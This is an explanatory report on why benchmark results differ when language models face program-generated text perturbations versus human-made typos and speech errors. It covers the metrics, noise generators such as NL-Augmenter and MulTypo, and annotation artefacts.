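# Why rule-based text perturbations and human-made noise give different robustness results in language benchmarks

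## Noise, perturbation and robustness

Researchers test language systems on imperfect text to learn how they will cope with real users. In these tests, the same question-answering systems appear less robust to typing errors inserted by a program than to those made by people. The pattern reverses for spoken questions, where the systems do worse when people read the questions aloud than when a speech synthesiser does.

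Ravichander, Dalmia and colleagues (2021), in *NoiseQA*, found this pattern in all four systems they tested. Keyboard input looked like the weakest point when programs generated the errors, and voice input did when people produced them. Although these systems are older than today's chat assistants, the disagreement matters in practice because a developer who had run only one of the tests could easily have spent the repair budget in the wrong place.

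Computer scientists have studied spelling errors since the 1960s, at first in order to correct them. According to the survey *Misspellings in natural language processing* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2026), most text on the web was edited until about 2010, so few people worried about how errors affected other software. In a 2007 experiment, errors in up to 40 per cent of words did less harm than expected to programs that sorted documents by topic. Social media then filled the web with unedited writing. In 2018 Yonatan Belinkov and Yonatan Bisk showed that misspelled input badly damaged the output of neural machine translation, which learns from example sentences, and research on misspellings then grew rapidly. Translation remained its main focus until about 2022.

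Since then attention has moved to large language models. Few academic groups can afford to retrain them, so most new papers measure how well the models withstand errors and leave fixing any weaknesses to the companies that build them. Sperduti and Moreo summarise 42 papers that propose methods against misspellings. Of the 28 that cover a language other than English, 25 concern translation, so the evidence outside translation is overwhelmingly English. They also found no standard benchmark for the problem, and most teams build their own test with their own errors.

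Chat assistants receive what users type or dictate without anyone editing it first. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (Hu, Segura and colleagues, 2026) points out that coding assistants now accept dictated instructions, and that some dictation tools use a second language model to rewrite the words before sending them, so the speaker may never read the text the assistant receives. Typing and dictation errors reduce current models' accuracy less than they reduced their predecessors'. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), a test of six models on French text, keyboard typos at the heavier of two settings lowered accuracy by between 0.89 and 4.02 percentage points.

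### Terms

Noise is any departure of an input from the standard written form of what its author meant. Sperduti and Moreo note that researchers often use the word only for non-standard spelling. The broader definition also covers errors in transcribed speech, such as a wrong word from a speech recogniser or a missing question mark, which are part of the puzzle this report examines.

A perturbation is a deliberate change that a tester makes to an input to see whether the system's output changes. Some perturbations are also noise, such as swapping two letters in a question. A misspelling in a customer's complaint is noise but not a perturbation, because no tester introduced it. Hu and colleagues shuffled the answer options of multiple-choice questions as a control, which is a perturbation but not noise, because the text stays in standard form.

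A benchmark is a fixed collection of inputs with correct answers and a scoring rule, on which anyone can compare systems. To test robustness, researchers usually take an existing benchmark as the clean version and prepare a noisy version of the same items, keeping the correct answers as they were. Robustness is then the degree to which a system keeps its performance on the noisy version, and the usual measure of it is the robustness drop:

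robustness drop = score on clean inputs − score on noisy inputs

This is the absolute drop, in points. Many papers divide it by the clean score to report a relative drop, the share of its original performance that the system lost. The choice can change how systems rank, as in the following example with two invented systems.

| System | Clean accuracy | Noisy accuracy | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
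|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 81% | 9 points | 10.0% |
| B | 60% | 53% | 7 points | 11.7% |

System A loses more points than the other system but a smaller share of its original score, so it is less robust in absolute terms and more robust in relative terms. The absolute drop measures how many more questions per hundred a system gets wrong, while the relative drop adjusts for the fact that a system with a lower original score has fewer points to lose.

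Real results can also rank differently depending on whether losses are measured in points or as a share of the clean score. When Hu and colleagues replaced letters with their neighbours on the keyboard, five models lost on average 4.2 points from a clean score of 71.8 on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and 4.1 points from 58.6 on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test built around common misconceptions. The loss on GSM8K was very slightly larger in points but smaller as a share of the clean score, at about 5.8 per cent against 7.0. The gap is small compared with the variation between models, but it changes which benchmark appears more affected. For spoken input, Hu and colleagues report an average loss of 9.7 per cent, or 6.2 points, so comparing their percentage with another paper's point loss would be badly misleading.

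Papers differ in how they report drops in performance. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*, report relative drops. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), which compares 41 models on identifying the purpose of a user's request, reports drops in points. Its discussion excludes 13 models with clean accuracy of 0.3 or lower, because a drop means little when a model is already nearly guessing. Among the rest, high clean accuracy did not guarantee robustness. Qwen2-7B-Instruct, which had the best clean accuracy, lost nearly nine times as much to typos as its successor, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, though this result rests on a single random draw of typos.

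Both kinds of drop are net figures, the difference between the number of answers that go from right to wrong when noise is added and the number that go from wrong to right. For translation, Anastasopoulos proposed in 2019 to measure instead the percentage of inputs for which the system gives exactly the same output on the clean and noisy versions, whether or not that output is correct. Such counts also need a baseline, because answers can change even when the input does not. Hu and colleagues ran identical clean questions twice and found that 7.5 per cent of the answers flipped because of small numerical differences between runs.

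### Scores and error rates

The score in these formulas depends on the task. Accuracy, the share of items the system gets right, suits multiple choice and classification, where an answer is either correct or not.

In question answering, F1 gives partial credit to an answer that shares words with the correct one. Precision is the share of the system's words that belong to the correct answer, recall is the share of the correct answer's words that the system produced, and F1 is twice their product divided by their sum. If the correct answer is "Denver Broncos" and the system returns "Denver Broncos defense", precision is 2/3, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.8, whereas the exact-match score would be zero.

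BLEU is a similar measure for translation. It calculates the proportions of single words and of two-, three- and four-word sequences in the output that also occur in a human reference translation. It then takes the geometric mean of the four proportions and lowers the score of outputs that are too short. Scores run from 0 to 100. A good translation scores poorly if its wording differs from the reference, so BLEU is most useful for comparing outputs against the same reference. Ravichander and colleagues also applied BLEU to the inputs, scoring each noisy question against its clean original. In that case, a low score means that the question was heavily altered and doesn't measure translation quality.

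Two further measures describe the noise itself. Character error rate is the smallest number of single-character substitutions, deletions and insertions that turn the clean text into the noisy text, divided by the number of characters in the clean text. Word error rate is the same calculation with whole words as the units. One of the clean questions in *NoiseQA* reads "What has a Lama determined to do?" It has 33 characters, counting spaces and the question mark, and seven words. The typo program of Ravichander and colleagues turned it into

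"Wjat has a Lsma determined yo do?"

Three letters differ, each in a different word. The character error rate is 3/33, or 9.1 per cent, and the word error rate is 3/7, or 42.9 per cent. If all three wrong letters had been in "determined", the character error rate would still be 9.1 per cent, but the word error rate would be 14.3 per cent.

A person who retyped the same question produced "WHat has a Lama determied to do?" Counting the capital "H" as an error gives two edits in two words, for a character error rate of 6.1 per cent and a word error rate of 28.6 per cent. Ignoring capitalisation leaves only the missing "n" and halves the rates to 3.0 and 14.3 per cent. Papers differ in how they treat capitals and punctuation, so their published error rates are comparable only when they follow the same convention.

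Neither rate measures how an error changes the meaning. The speech recogniser transcribed the question as "what has a llama determined to do". Ignoring capitals and the missing question mark, this has one wrong character in 32 and one wrong word in seven, almost exactly the rates for "determied", but the question is now about an animal.

### Why a typo hurts a model at all

A person who reads "determied" hardly slows down, but most language models do not receive text as letters. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It replaces each token with a number that identifies a list of values the model learned for that token in training. The most common way to build the vocabulary is byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair. Common words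 therefore become single tokens, while rare strings remain split into several.

A misspelling turns a common word into a rare string. Altıntaş and colleagues give the example of "doctor", which the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o model treats as one token:

- before the typo: "doctor" → doctor
- after the typo: "doctro" → doct + ro

The model no longer uses the values it learned for "doctor". It uses the values for two fragments instead, which it learned from all the other words that contain them. These fragments can be misleading. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) gives an example in which "young" is one token but "youneg" becomes "you" and "neg". Common errors may not be split this way. If "teh" appeared often enough in the text used to build the tokenizer's vocabulary, it can be a token of its own.

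Fragmentation accounts for part of the damage, and several experiments help estimate how much. Hu and colleagues ran each clean question and its altered version through the tested model's tokenizer and measured the share of original tokens that remained. Across their typed and spoken perturbations, performance fell less when more of the original tokens remained, with a correlation of 0.79. Adding tokens while leaving the originals in place did little harm. This is only a correlation, and perturbations that remove more of the original tokens are also likely to remove more of the content.

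Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, separated the two effects more directly. They took words that are normally single tokens for the model Llama2-7B and either split them without changing the spelling, for instance "cats" into "ca" and "ts", or introduced a typo and let the tokenizer split the result. They then checked, layer by layer, whether the model's internal state at the last fragment was closest to the vector for the original whole word. This happened in at least one layer for 93 per cent of the words that were only split, and for 66 per cent of those with a typo. The model's early and middle layers can therefore largely undo an unusual split of a correctly spelled word, but they do much worse when a letter is also wrong.

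Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, reached a compatible result with whole prompts. They changed how the prompts were split into tokens without changing any characters. As OLMo-2-7B trained, the internal states these prompts produced moved closer to those from the standard tokenization in every layer they tracked except the last. The difference never vanished, and it still changed some answers.

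Typos also reduce the accuracy of models without a subword vocabulary, so tokenization does not fully explain this loss. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models that were identical except for the tokenizer, including one that reads text byte by byte. On English spelling and grammar errors, the byte-level model lost 4 per cent of its clean accuracy, compared with an average of 11. On a second English set, with typing slips, scanning errors and missing spaces, it lost 14 per cent, compared with an average of 15. Ravichander and colleagues had seen something similar in 2021, when a system that read characters as well as words lost about as much to typos as one that read subword tokens.

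In *Beyond Clean Accuracy*, Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026) compared BERT, a subword model from 2018, with PIXEL, which receives text as an image, so a typo changes only a small patch of its input. PIXEL lost substantially less accuracy than BERT as typos increased and could overtake it under heavy noise, but it was weaker on clean English and much harder to train for a new task.

Some errors do harm without splitting a word into more tokens. Altıntaş and colleagues changed "week" to "weak" in the prompt "The number of days in a week is". Both words are single tokens, but the change still made 6 of the 14 models fail.

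## How programs generate noisy text

Most of the typos in the experiments described so far came from programs. A typical program picks a word at random, changes one of its letters by a fixed rule, and repeats until it has made the requested number of changes. Other programs pass the whole sentence through a translator, a speech synthesiser or a language model. Researchers call all of these programs noise generators.

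### One question, ten generators

The table shows how ten common generators can alter the question "What has a Lama determined to do?" Ravichander and colleagues published the outputs for neighbouring keys, back-translation and synthetic speech. The other seven are hand-made illustrations.

| Generator | Output |
|---|---|
| Adjacent-letter swap | What has a Lama detremined to do? |
| Deletion | What has a Lama detemined to do? |
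| Insertion | What has a Lama deterkmined to do? |
| Random substitution | What has a Lama detexmined to do? |
| Neighbouring-key substitution | Wjat has a Lsma determined yo do? |
| Forced capitals | What has a LAMA determined to do? |
| Synonym replacement | What has a Lama ascertained to do? |
| Back-translation | What has a Lama decided to do? |
| Synthetic speech and recogniser | what has a llama determined to do |
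| Rewriting by a language model | Wat has a Lama determned to do? |

Even the simplest rule leaves the designer several decisions. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) swapped one pair of letters in every word of four letters or more, leaving the first and last letters alone. Their rule would turn the question into "Waht has a Lmaa detremined to do?", which damages three of its seven words. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, Moradi and Samwald (2021) capped the number of changes per text at between one and four. At the lowest setting only one word changes, as in the table. Both papers call the operation swapping, but the first rule damages three times as many words in this question as the second does at that setting.

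Moradi and Samwald inserted and deleted letters only in words of at least three letters, and never deleted the first or last letter. Random substitution draws the new letter from the whole alphabet, so it can replace an "r" with an "x", while neighbouring-key substitution draws only from nearby keys. In the version Ravichander and colleagues used, each word has a 25 per cent chance of getting an error, and the new letter is the one beside the original on the same keyboard row. A seven-word question therefore gets 1.75 errors on average. The one in the table got three, and about a quarter of questions that long get three or more.

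Designers also decide which words to protect. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026) describes a generator that deletes mainly filler words, such as "and" or "actually", to spare the important part of the prompt. This probably makes the test milder. When Ravichander and colleagues corrupted every noun and adjective in their questions, BERT lost 11.7 points of F1, compared with 6.7 when they corrupted the conjunctions, pronouns and articles.

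One perturbation in Moradi and Samwald's program switches the case of either the first letter or every letter of a chosen word. This has no effect on a system that first converts its input to lower case.

Synonym replacement needs a dictionary and a rule for choosing words from it. Moradi and Samwald used WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and their program changed "precious stone" to "valued rock". A program that ignores context can pick a synonym for the wrong sense. "Ascertained" can replace "determined" in "determined the cause", but not in the question about the Lama. Moradi and Samwald therefore checked these outputs by hand before using them.

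In back-translation, a program translates a sentence into another language and then back again. The designer chooses the intermediate language and the translation models, but cannot directly control how much the sentence changes. Ravichander and colleagues used German, to imitate a person who asks a question in German and relies on a translator. They admit the imitation is imperfect, because the intermediate German is machine output and resembles the text that translation systems are trained on. The back-translated question "What has a Lama decided to do?" is also good English, so it is a perturbation of the original but hardly noise.

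One study generated speech noise by having Google's synthesiser read each question aloud and Google's recogniser transcribe it. The designer of such a test chooses the voice and the recogniser. Across eight synthetic voices, covering four accents and two genders, all four question-answering systems did best on the American accent, for which Google had optimised the recogniser, and worst on the British one.

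The newest method is to have a language model write the errors. *When is Routing Meaningful?* (2026) prompts Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to write ten versions of a query with character-level errors, then keeps five distinct ones. The prompt includes examples such as "gello" for a neighbouring key, "thng" for a missing letter and "b3st" for a look-alike character. It describes much the same rules as the older programs but doesn't specify how many errors to make or where. The paper uses four more prompts to generate word changes, syntax changes, paraphrases and rambling versions.

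*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) uses a similar method, and one of its five rewriting instructions calls for typos and irregular spacing. Such errors may not be equivalent to those from a fixed rule. *perturber* (2026), a service that supplies both kinds, notes that they "may degrade models differently".

### Why researchers generate noise

One reason to generate noise with programs is that they can process far more text than human annotators. Ravichander and colleagues ran their generators over about 90,000 training questions, whereas their three annotators retyped a test set of 1,190. The existing benchmark supplies the clean questions and correct answers, so nobody has to relabel the data as long as the errors don't change the answers. The same code works for sentiment analysis, arithmetic or translation, and adapting a typo generator to another alphabetic language may take little more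 than a new keyboard layout. Another laboratory can reproduce the test by running the code with the same random seed.

Rules that edit letters also let researchers control the amount of noise. A researcher can corrupt 10 per cent of the words in a test, then 40 per cent, and measure how much the extra errors hurt performance while everything else stays the same. Ravichander and colleagues could set the rate of their keyboard noise, but their speech and translation systems were black boxes with no such setting. They treat the keyboard rate as a design decision, which can match the errors a developer expects or exceed them as a stress test. Some generators, such as KaziText, instead take their rates from counts of errors in human writing.

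### NL-Augmenter, a shared library

Dhole, Gangal and colleagues (2021) built the *NL-Augmenter* library by offering co-authorship to researchers who submitted short Python programs, and more than a hundred people contributed. The library launched with 117 transformations, which alter a text, and 23 filters, which select texts with a given property such as length.

Only some of the transformations produce noise. There are programs for keyboard typos, missing accents, stray spaces, scanning errors and hesitations such as "um". Other transformations convert sums of money into another currency, swap people's names, or reorder a sentence so that it sounds like Yoda from *Star Wars*. Each has default settings. For example, the random-capitals program capitalizes each letter with a probability of 10 per cent, and one of the misspelling programs replaces a word that has a known misspelling with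 a probability of 20 per cent. Programs with similar names can also behave differently. The library's keyboard generator turned "indicate" into "indicatx", which the same-row rule in *NoiseQA* would not allow because "e" and "x" are two rows apart.

Dhole and colleagues tested about fifty of the transformations on two datasets of film reviews, one of paired questions that may be duplicates, and MNLI, in which a system judges whether one sentence follows from another. They altered a random fifth of each validation set and ran one model per dataset, each a version of BERT or its successor RoBERTa. Replacing letters with look-alikes caused some of the largest drops in accuracy, from 94 to 56 per cent on the shorter film reviews and from 91 to 47 per cent on MNLI.

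Changes to characters generally hurt performance more than changes to vocabulary. The paper reports an average loss of 31 points on MNLI for character-level changes and 4.4 for lexical ones, but the first figure comes from a single transformation and the second from 30. The longer film reviews give slightly better evidence for the same pattern, with an average loss of 26 points over two character-level transformations and 2.4 over 25 lexical ones.

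Transformations that contributors had labelled as always preserving meaning lowered MNLI scores by 11.2 points, while those labelled as possibly changing it lowered them by 4.8. Dhole and colleagues suggest that models may rely on familiar surface forms more than on meaning. They also warn that people assigned many of the labels by hand, perhaps inconsistently, so the surprising result could come from the labelling.

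Averages across a library this varied hide how often each program changes the text. On MNLI, transformations that rely on a trained model lowered scores by 11.8 points and rule-based ones by 8.1, but the model-based programs changed 93 per cent of the sentences on average and the rule-based ones only 64 per cent. Dividing the loss by the share of sentences changed, which is a rough correction, gives about 12.7 points for both. At least one result in the tables looks like a failed run, because a transformation that changed almost none of the sentences in the shorter film reviews has a recorded loss of 94 points, the model's entire clean score. Dhole and colleagues call the analysis shallow. The library is more useful as a collection of tools than as evidence of which noise lowers scores most.

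### MulTypo, a generator that imitates typing

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, built MulTypo, a generator based on earlier research into how people mistype. It covers 12 languages, including English, Arabic, Hindi and Russian, and looks up the keyboard layout for each.

The user sets a typo rate, and the program multiplies it by the number of words and rounds the result to get the number of typos. For the seven-word question about the Lama, a rate of 10 per cent gives 0.7, which rounds to one typo, and 40 per cent gives three. The program then makes three random choices.

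1. It picks a word. Longer words attract more typos, so the probability of choosing a word *w* is √|*w*| / Σ√|*w*|, where |*w*| is its length in letters and the sum runs over all the words. One-letter words are ineligible. "Determined" has ten letters and a weight of 3.16, out of a total of 11.72 for the six eligible words, so its chance is about 27 per cent. With equal weights it would be 17 per cent.
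2. It picks a position in the word. The first letter has a weight of zero, because people rarely get it wrong. The weights then rise evenly from 0.1 for the second letter to 0.2 for the last, which makes the final "d" of "determined" twice as likely to suffer as the first "e".
3. It picks an operation. Replacement, deletion and transposition each have a probability of 28.25 per cent, and insertion, which is rarer in human typing, has 15.25 per cent.

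A replacement uses an adjacent key on the same row. A transposition swaps two letters only if a trained typist would use different hands for them, since these swaps tend to happen when one hand gets ahead of the other. In "determined" this allows "detemrined" and "determiend" but not "detremined", the output of the simple swap in the table above, because the left hand types both "e" and "r". The swap can also involve the space after a word, as in "de rTeile" for the German "der Teile". After each typo the program halves that word's weight to spread errors through the sentence, and it checks that a new error does not undo an earlier one.

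MulTypo does not alter digits or number words such as "three" and "hundred". Zhao and colleagues accept that this makes the noise a little less realistic, because they wanted to measure how typos affect models' performance, and changing a number would change the problem.

The tests covered 18 open models with at most 13 billion parameters. These were three sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2, with a base version and an instruction-trained version of each size. The five tasks were sentence inference (XNLI), reading comprehension (Belebele), knowledge questions (MMMLU), school arithmetic (MGSM) and translation (Flores200). The test items and the worked examples in the prompt contained typos, but the instructions did not.

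At a 10 per cent typo rate, the instruction-tuned models lost between 3.7 and 9.9 per cent of their clean score, averaged over tasks and languages. Larger Gemma and OLMo models lost less than smaller ones. The loss fell from 9.9 per cent for the smallest Gemma model to 3.7 for the largest, and from 9.5 to 4.3 per cent for OLMo, but the smallest and largest Qwen models both lost 5.7 per cent. Scores dropped most on arithmetic. The Qwen models fell from about 40 to about 27 on MGSM when the typo rate reached 70 per cent, while their XNLI scores barely changed at 10 per cent. Instruction tuning raised scores without making the models more robust, and adding examples to the prompt did not narrow the gap between clean and noisy scores.

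The effect of noise varied widely by language. At the 10 per cent rate, the Gemma models lost 11.9 per cent in Russian and 10.6 per cent in Bengali, but scored slightly higher in English than they did without noise. Zhao and colleagues describe English as consistently the most robust language, and their figures support this for Gemma and OLMo. But the Qwen models lost 5.6 per cent in English and less than that in French, German and Russian.

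#### How human are its typos?

To test whether MulTypo's errors look real, Zhao and colleagues showed people 30 corrupted sentences in their language, 15 from MulTypo and 15 from a naive generator that applies the same four operations but ignores the keyboard layout. At least 15 people per language marked each sentence as natural or unnatural. English raters judged an average of 10.0 of MulTypo's 15 sentences natural, compared with 4.8 of the naive generator's. MulTypo did significantly better in 11 of the 12 languages, while in Arabic the naive generator did slightly better.

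This is decent evidence that MulTypo's errors look more plausible than random ones, but weaker evidence that they look human. None of the sentences contained human-made errors, so there was no human score to compare with. The instructions also gave raters an example of a natural typo, one influenced by the keyboard layout or adjacent keys, and that influence is what distinguishes MulTypo from the random baseline. Raters found sentences with more typos less natural, whichever program had made the typos.

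In a second check, Zhao and colleagues gave a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model the same tasks with three kinds of typo: naive ones, MulTypo's, and human errors collected from Wikipedia's edit history and inserted by a program. The table gives the model's scores on two of the tasks, averaged over English, German, French and Hindi.

| Typos | MGSM, 10% | MGSM, 40% | MGSM, 70% | Belebele, 10% | Belebele, 40% | Belebele, 70% |
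|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 46.9 | 26.0 | 12.0 | 74.8 | 63.2 | 56.2 |
| Wikipedia errors | 53.3 | 36.2 | 16.4 | 73.1 | 63.6 | 52.7 |
| MulTypo | 53.8 | 42.7 | 38.8 | 76.6 | 64.9 | 61.9 |

In Zhao and colleagues' results, MulTypo did the least harm of the three in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and rate, often by a wide margin. They nonetheless conclude that its effect generally lies between the other two, and they take this as support for its realism. They suggest that models cope better with realistic typos because similar ones appeared in their training data. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why the real errors, collected from Wikipedia, did more harm than MulTypo's imitations. This may be partly because some of the Wikipedia errors replace a word with another that has a different meaning. MulTypo also leaves numbers unchanged, which probably helps on arithmetic problems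 if the Wikipedia errors could fall on number words.

MulTypo models only physical keyboards. People make different typos on phones, which often correct them automatically. MulTypo does not yet support Chinese, because people usually type it by spelling the sound and choosing a character from a list.

### Human errors inserted by a program

People made the Wikipedia errors in that comparison, but a program selected where to insert them. Researchers disagree about whether such injected human errors count as human noise.

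Belinkov and Bisk wanted to test translation on text with real mistakes, which they called natural noise, but no collection paired such text with correct translations. So they built a look-up table of errors from corrections in Wikipedia's history and from marked essays by language learners. Wherever a word in their test had a recorded error, the program replaced the word with that error, choosing at random if there were several. The table covered 41 per cent of the words in the French test, 40 per cent of the German and 51 per cent of the Czech.

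Ravichander and colleagues used the same technique with 1,742 misspellings from a Wikipedia list. They classed the result as synthetic because the errors had been applied "outside of their original context", and reserved the term "natural" for questions that their annotators had retyped or spoken.

The two definitions apply the word to different things. Belinkov and Bisk use it for a misspelled string that someone once wrote in place of the intended word. Ravichander and colleagues use it for the whole event of a person making a particular error in a particular sentence while trying to write it. In the retyped Lama question, for example, an annotator typed "determied" once. If a researcher copied that string into a list and had a program insert it wherever a benchmark contains "determined", the spelling would still come from a person, but its frequency and surroundings would not.

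There is a good case for the broader use of the word, because human misspellings are hard to program. The French corrections were mostly wrong accents, words confused with others that sound the same, and wrong verb endings. The Czech essays contained wrong consonants, wrong inflections and colloquial forms. Keyboard rules would not produce most of these errors. A test that injects such errors can therefore show whether a system recognises the misspellings people produce, and whether those are harder for it than a program's misspellings at the same rate.

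How much real users' errors will harm translation depends on how often people make errors, which words they get wrong, and who they are. Belinkov and Bisk's program inserted an error wherever it had one for a word, so up to half of the words were wrong. It was as likely to choose a rare error as a common one, and it put the mistakes of people learning Czech into transcripts of prepared public talks. Their scores are therefore a poor guide to how well a system would translate a real person's writing.

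Ravichander and colleagues did not entirely keep to their own distinction. They injected misspellings into 2,716 questions that contained a commonly misspelled word, found that BERT lost 6.1 points of F1, and described this as the loss "we would likely see in real-life user interactions". By their own argument the figure cannot show that, because every question contained such a word and the program misspelled it every time.

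Errors made by people can also be hard for models to handle. Moradi and Samwald included a list of common human misspellings among their seven character-level perturbations and tested four models from before 2020 on five tasks. The misspellings lowered scores the most in all 20 combinations of model and task. They reduced BERT's score for sorting questions by type from 90.4 to 58.4, while the other six perturbations left it at 76 or higher.

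The Wikipedia errors that Zhao and colleagues used come from *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (2025), by Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi. Its test sets are existing benchmarks with those errors inserted by a program, so "real-world" in the title applies to the misspellings but not to the sentences containing them.

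## How people produce noisy text for benchmarks

The human misspellings described so far came from lists, and a program chose where to put them. Other benchmarks use whole noisy sentences written by people. Their designers often call this noise natural or real-world, but people produce it in four quite different ways. They make mistakes while copying a sentence, change a sentence because a researcher asked them to, disguise a word so that a filter misses it, or write a message for their own reasons.

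| What the person was doing | Example | What the text contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a given sentence | "determied" for "determined" | Accidental slips | The copyist's own wording and gaps in spelling knowledge |
| Changing a sentence on instruction | "from San Jose 2 NYC" | The changes the researcher asked for | Accidents, and changes the researcher did not think of |
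| Disguising a word | "ign0rant" | Respellings that readers can still decode | Writers with no reason to hide anything |
| Writing for their own purposes | "tbh", "this is so kawaii" | Errors, slang and informal style mixed together | A clean version and a ready-made correct answer |

Copying and instructed changes both produce annotator-made noise, because researchers hire people to do them. Found noise comes from forum posts and other messages that people wrote for their own reasons. Disguised words also begin as found noise, but in the main experiments described below, a program inserts them into other sentences.

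### Copying a given sentence

Ravichander and colleagues collected human noise by having annotators retype questions and read them aloud. People copying a sentence try to get it right, so their errors are accidental. Hired annotators cannot easily make such errors on request. In *On the Robustness of Intent Classification and Slot Labeling*, Sengupta, Krone and Mansour (2021) had trained annotators write five kinds of altered text but used a program to insert the misspellings, partly because "purposeful introduction of misspellings is not a natural task".

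Copying differs from composing because the copyist sees the correct spelling of every word. Uncertainty about whether "definitely" contains an "a" should therefore cause few errors, but typing slips should remain. Copying also fixes the wording, whereas someone composing a question may leave out a word, start again halfway or choose an odd phrase. Similarly, someone reading a prepared question aloud doesn't need to pause and think. These expectations come from the procedure, not from measurements. Measuring the effect would require two groups to type the same questions, one by copying them and the other by composing them from a description of what to ask.

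### Changing a sentence on instruction

*On the Robustness of Goal Oriented Dialogue Systems to Real-World Noise* (Krone, Sengupta and Mansour, 2021), an earlier paper from the same Amazon team, tests systems that carry out requests such as booking a flight or playing a song. These systems identify the purpose of a request (intent classification) and mark the words that supply its details (slot labelling). In "Play a song by Bob Dylan", the intent is to play music and "Bob Dylan" fills the artist slot. The remaining words, "Play a song by", are the carrier phrase.

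The team started with the test sets of two public benchmarks, ATIS (893 requests about air travel) and Snips (700 voice-assistant commands). To limit the cost, they had annotators alter only about 200 requests from each. The annotators could change the carrier phrase but not the slot values. For example, in "book a flight from San Jose to NYC", a synonym change gives "reserve a flight", a paraphrase gives "can you book me a flight", a change of word form gives "start booking a flight", and an abbreviation gives "San Jose 2 NYC". The team left out requests for which the annotators could find no workable change, which reduced the ATIS abbreviation set to 99 requests. Other specialists then inspected a quarter of each set, and at least 95 per cent of that sample had to look realistic and fit its category.

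A program made two more test sets from all the requests, one in capitals and one with 15 per cent of the words misspelled using a public list of human errors. The table shows how many points BERT lost on each set, in accuracy for intents and F1 for slots. Each cell gives the figure for ATIS first, then Snips.

| Test set | Made by | Requests | Intent loss | Slot loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All capitals | Program | 893 / 700 | 25.7 / 75.7 | 79.4 / 91.3 |
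| Misspellings | Program, from a list of human errors | 893 / 700 | 1.5 / 0.3 | 8.6 / 5.1 |
| Abbreviations | Annotators | 99 / 98 | 9.5 / 1.0 | 16.0 / 10.6 |
| Word forms | Annotators | 115 / 101 | 0.9 / 1.1 | −1.2 / 10.6 |
| Synonyms | Annotators | 225 / 201 | 39.3 / 0.5 | 2.4 / 0.4 |
| Paraphrases | Annotators | 217 / 197 | 6.2 / 0.3 | 1.6 / 1.8 |

Across these results, Krone and colleagues report an average loss of 13.5 points for intents and 18.9 for slots. Without the all-capitals sets, the averages fall to about 6.1 and 5.6 points. BERT's vocabulary did not include most words in all capitals, so its tokenizer split "WOULD" into "W", "O", "U" and "LD".

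The average loss on the four kinds of text that annotators wrote was 7.4 points for intents and 5.3 for slots. Two-thirds of the intent loss comes from a single result, synonyms in ATIS, and without it the average intent loss is 2.8 points. BERT had learned to associate "flight" with one intent and "plane" with another, so swapping the words changed its answer. The carrier phrases in ATIS use only 430 different words, compared with 842 in Snips, which probably led BERT to rely on single words.

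One of the Snips slot scores is probably a mistake, because the rows for abbreviations and word forms both show 95.8 on clean text and 85.2 on altered text. In the later paper, Sengupta and colleagues give 96.5 for altered word forms and describe the model as robust to them. With that correction, the average slot loss without capitals is about 4.5 points. On test sets of the same size, they also report a loss of 19.8 points for ATIS synonyms, half the original, and 18.6 points for ATIS paraphrases, three times the original, yet they repeat the earlier headline averages. Because the losses changed this much, those on individual sets are rough estimates at best.

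The ban on changing slot values kept the correct answers valid, because every labelled city or artist name stayed as it was. It also protected words that real users often get wrong, so the results may understate how much real noise lowers slot scores. In the misspelling sets, where the program could alter slot values, for instance by turning "night" into "nite", slot scores fell by 8.6 and 5.1 points while intent accuracy hardly changed. This comparison is only suggestive, because abbreviations in the words around the slot values also lowered slot scores.

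Leaving out requests that annotators could not alter also made the sets less representative. The ATIS abbreviation set covers 13 of the original 20 intents. BERT's slot score on the original versions of these requests was 91.9, compared with 95.6 on the full test set. Krone and colleagues measured each drop in score against clean versions of the same requests, so the selection does not distort the comparison, but the result holds only for requests that an annotator could abbreviate.

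Most of the annotators' changes were also not noise. "Reserve a flight" is good English, and only the abbreviations clearly depart from standard writing. The quality check does not show how common any of the changes are, because a specialist can recognise a plausible request without knowing how many users write that way.

### Annotation artefacts

Annotation artefacts are patterns in a dataset that come from the way annotators worked rather than the task itself. One cause is that a few people often write most of the examples. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, examined three benchmarks in which annotators wrote full sentences. In OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, one of the 84 annotators wrote 24 per cent of the examples, and a BERT model could recognise that person's questions with an F1 of 0.8.

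Geva and colleagues then held back all the questions by five of the less productive annotators, trained a model on the rest and tested it on the held-back questions. They did this with five different groups, and each time accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random selection of the same size. The other two benchmarks gave mixed results, with drops in about half the trials. For OpenBookQA's most productive annotators, adding a small share of one person's questions to the training data raised accuracy on the rest of that person's questions by 10 to 20 points, so their questions weren't simply harder.

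The noise in a benchmark probably depends on who produced it. Only three people did the retyping for *NoiseQA*, so the typos reflect their habits and typing speeds, and a fourth person might have made noticeably more or fewer typos.

Annotators also imitate the examples in their instructions. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, found the most common word pattern in the instruction examples of 14 benchmarks, then searched for it in the text annotators wrote. On average, the pattern occurred in 73 per cent of the instruction examples and 60.5 per cent of the collected items. In one benchmark about the duration of events, all the instruction examples used "how long", and so did 88 per cent of the annotators' questions, although they could have asked for "the duration of" an event instead. In the two benchmarks where Parmar and colleagues could compare, annotators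 who had seen no examples used the pattern much less.

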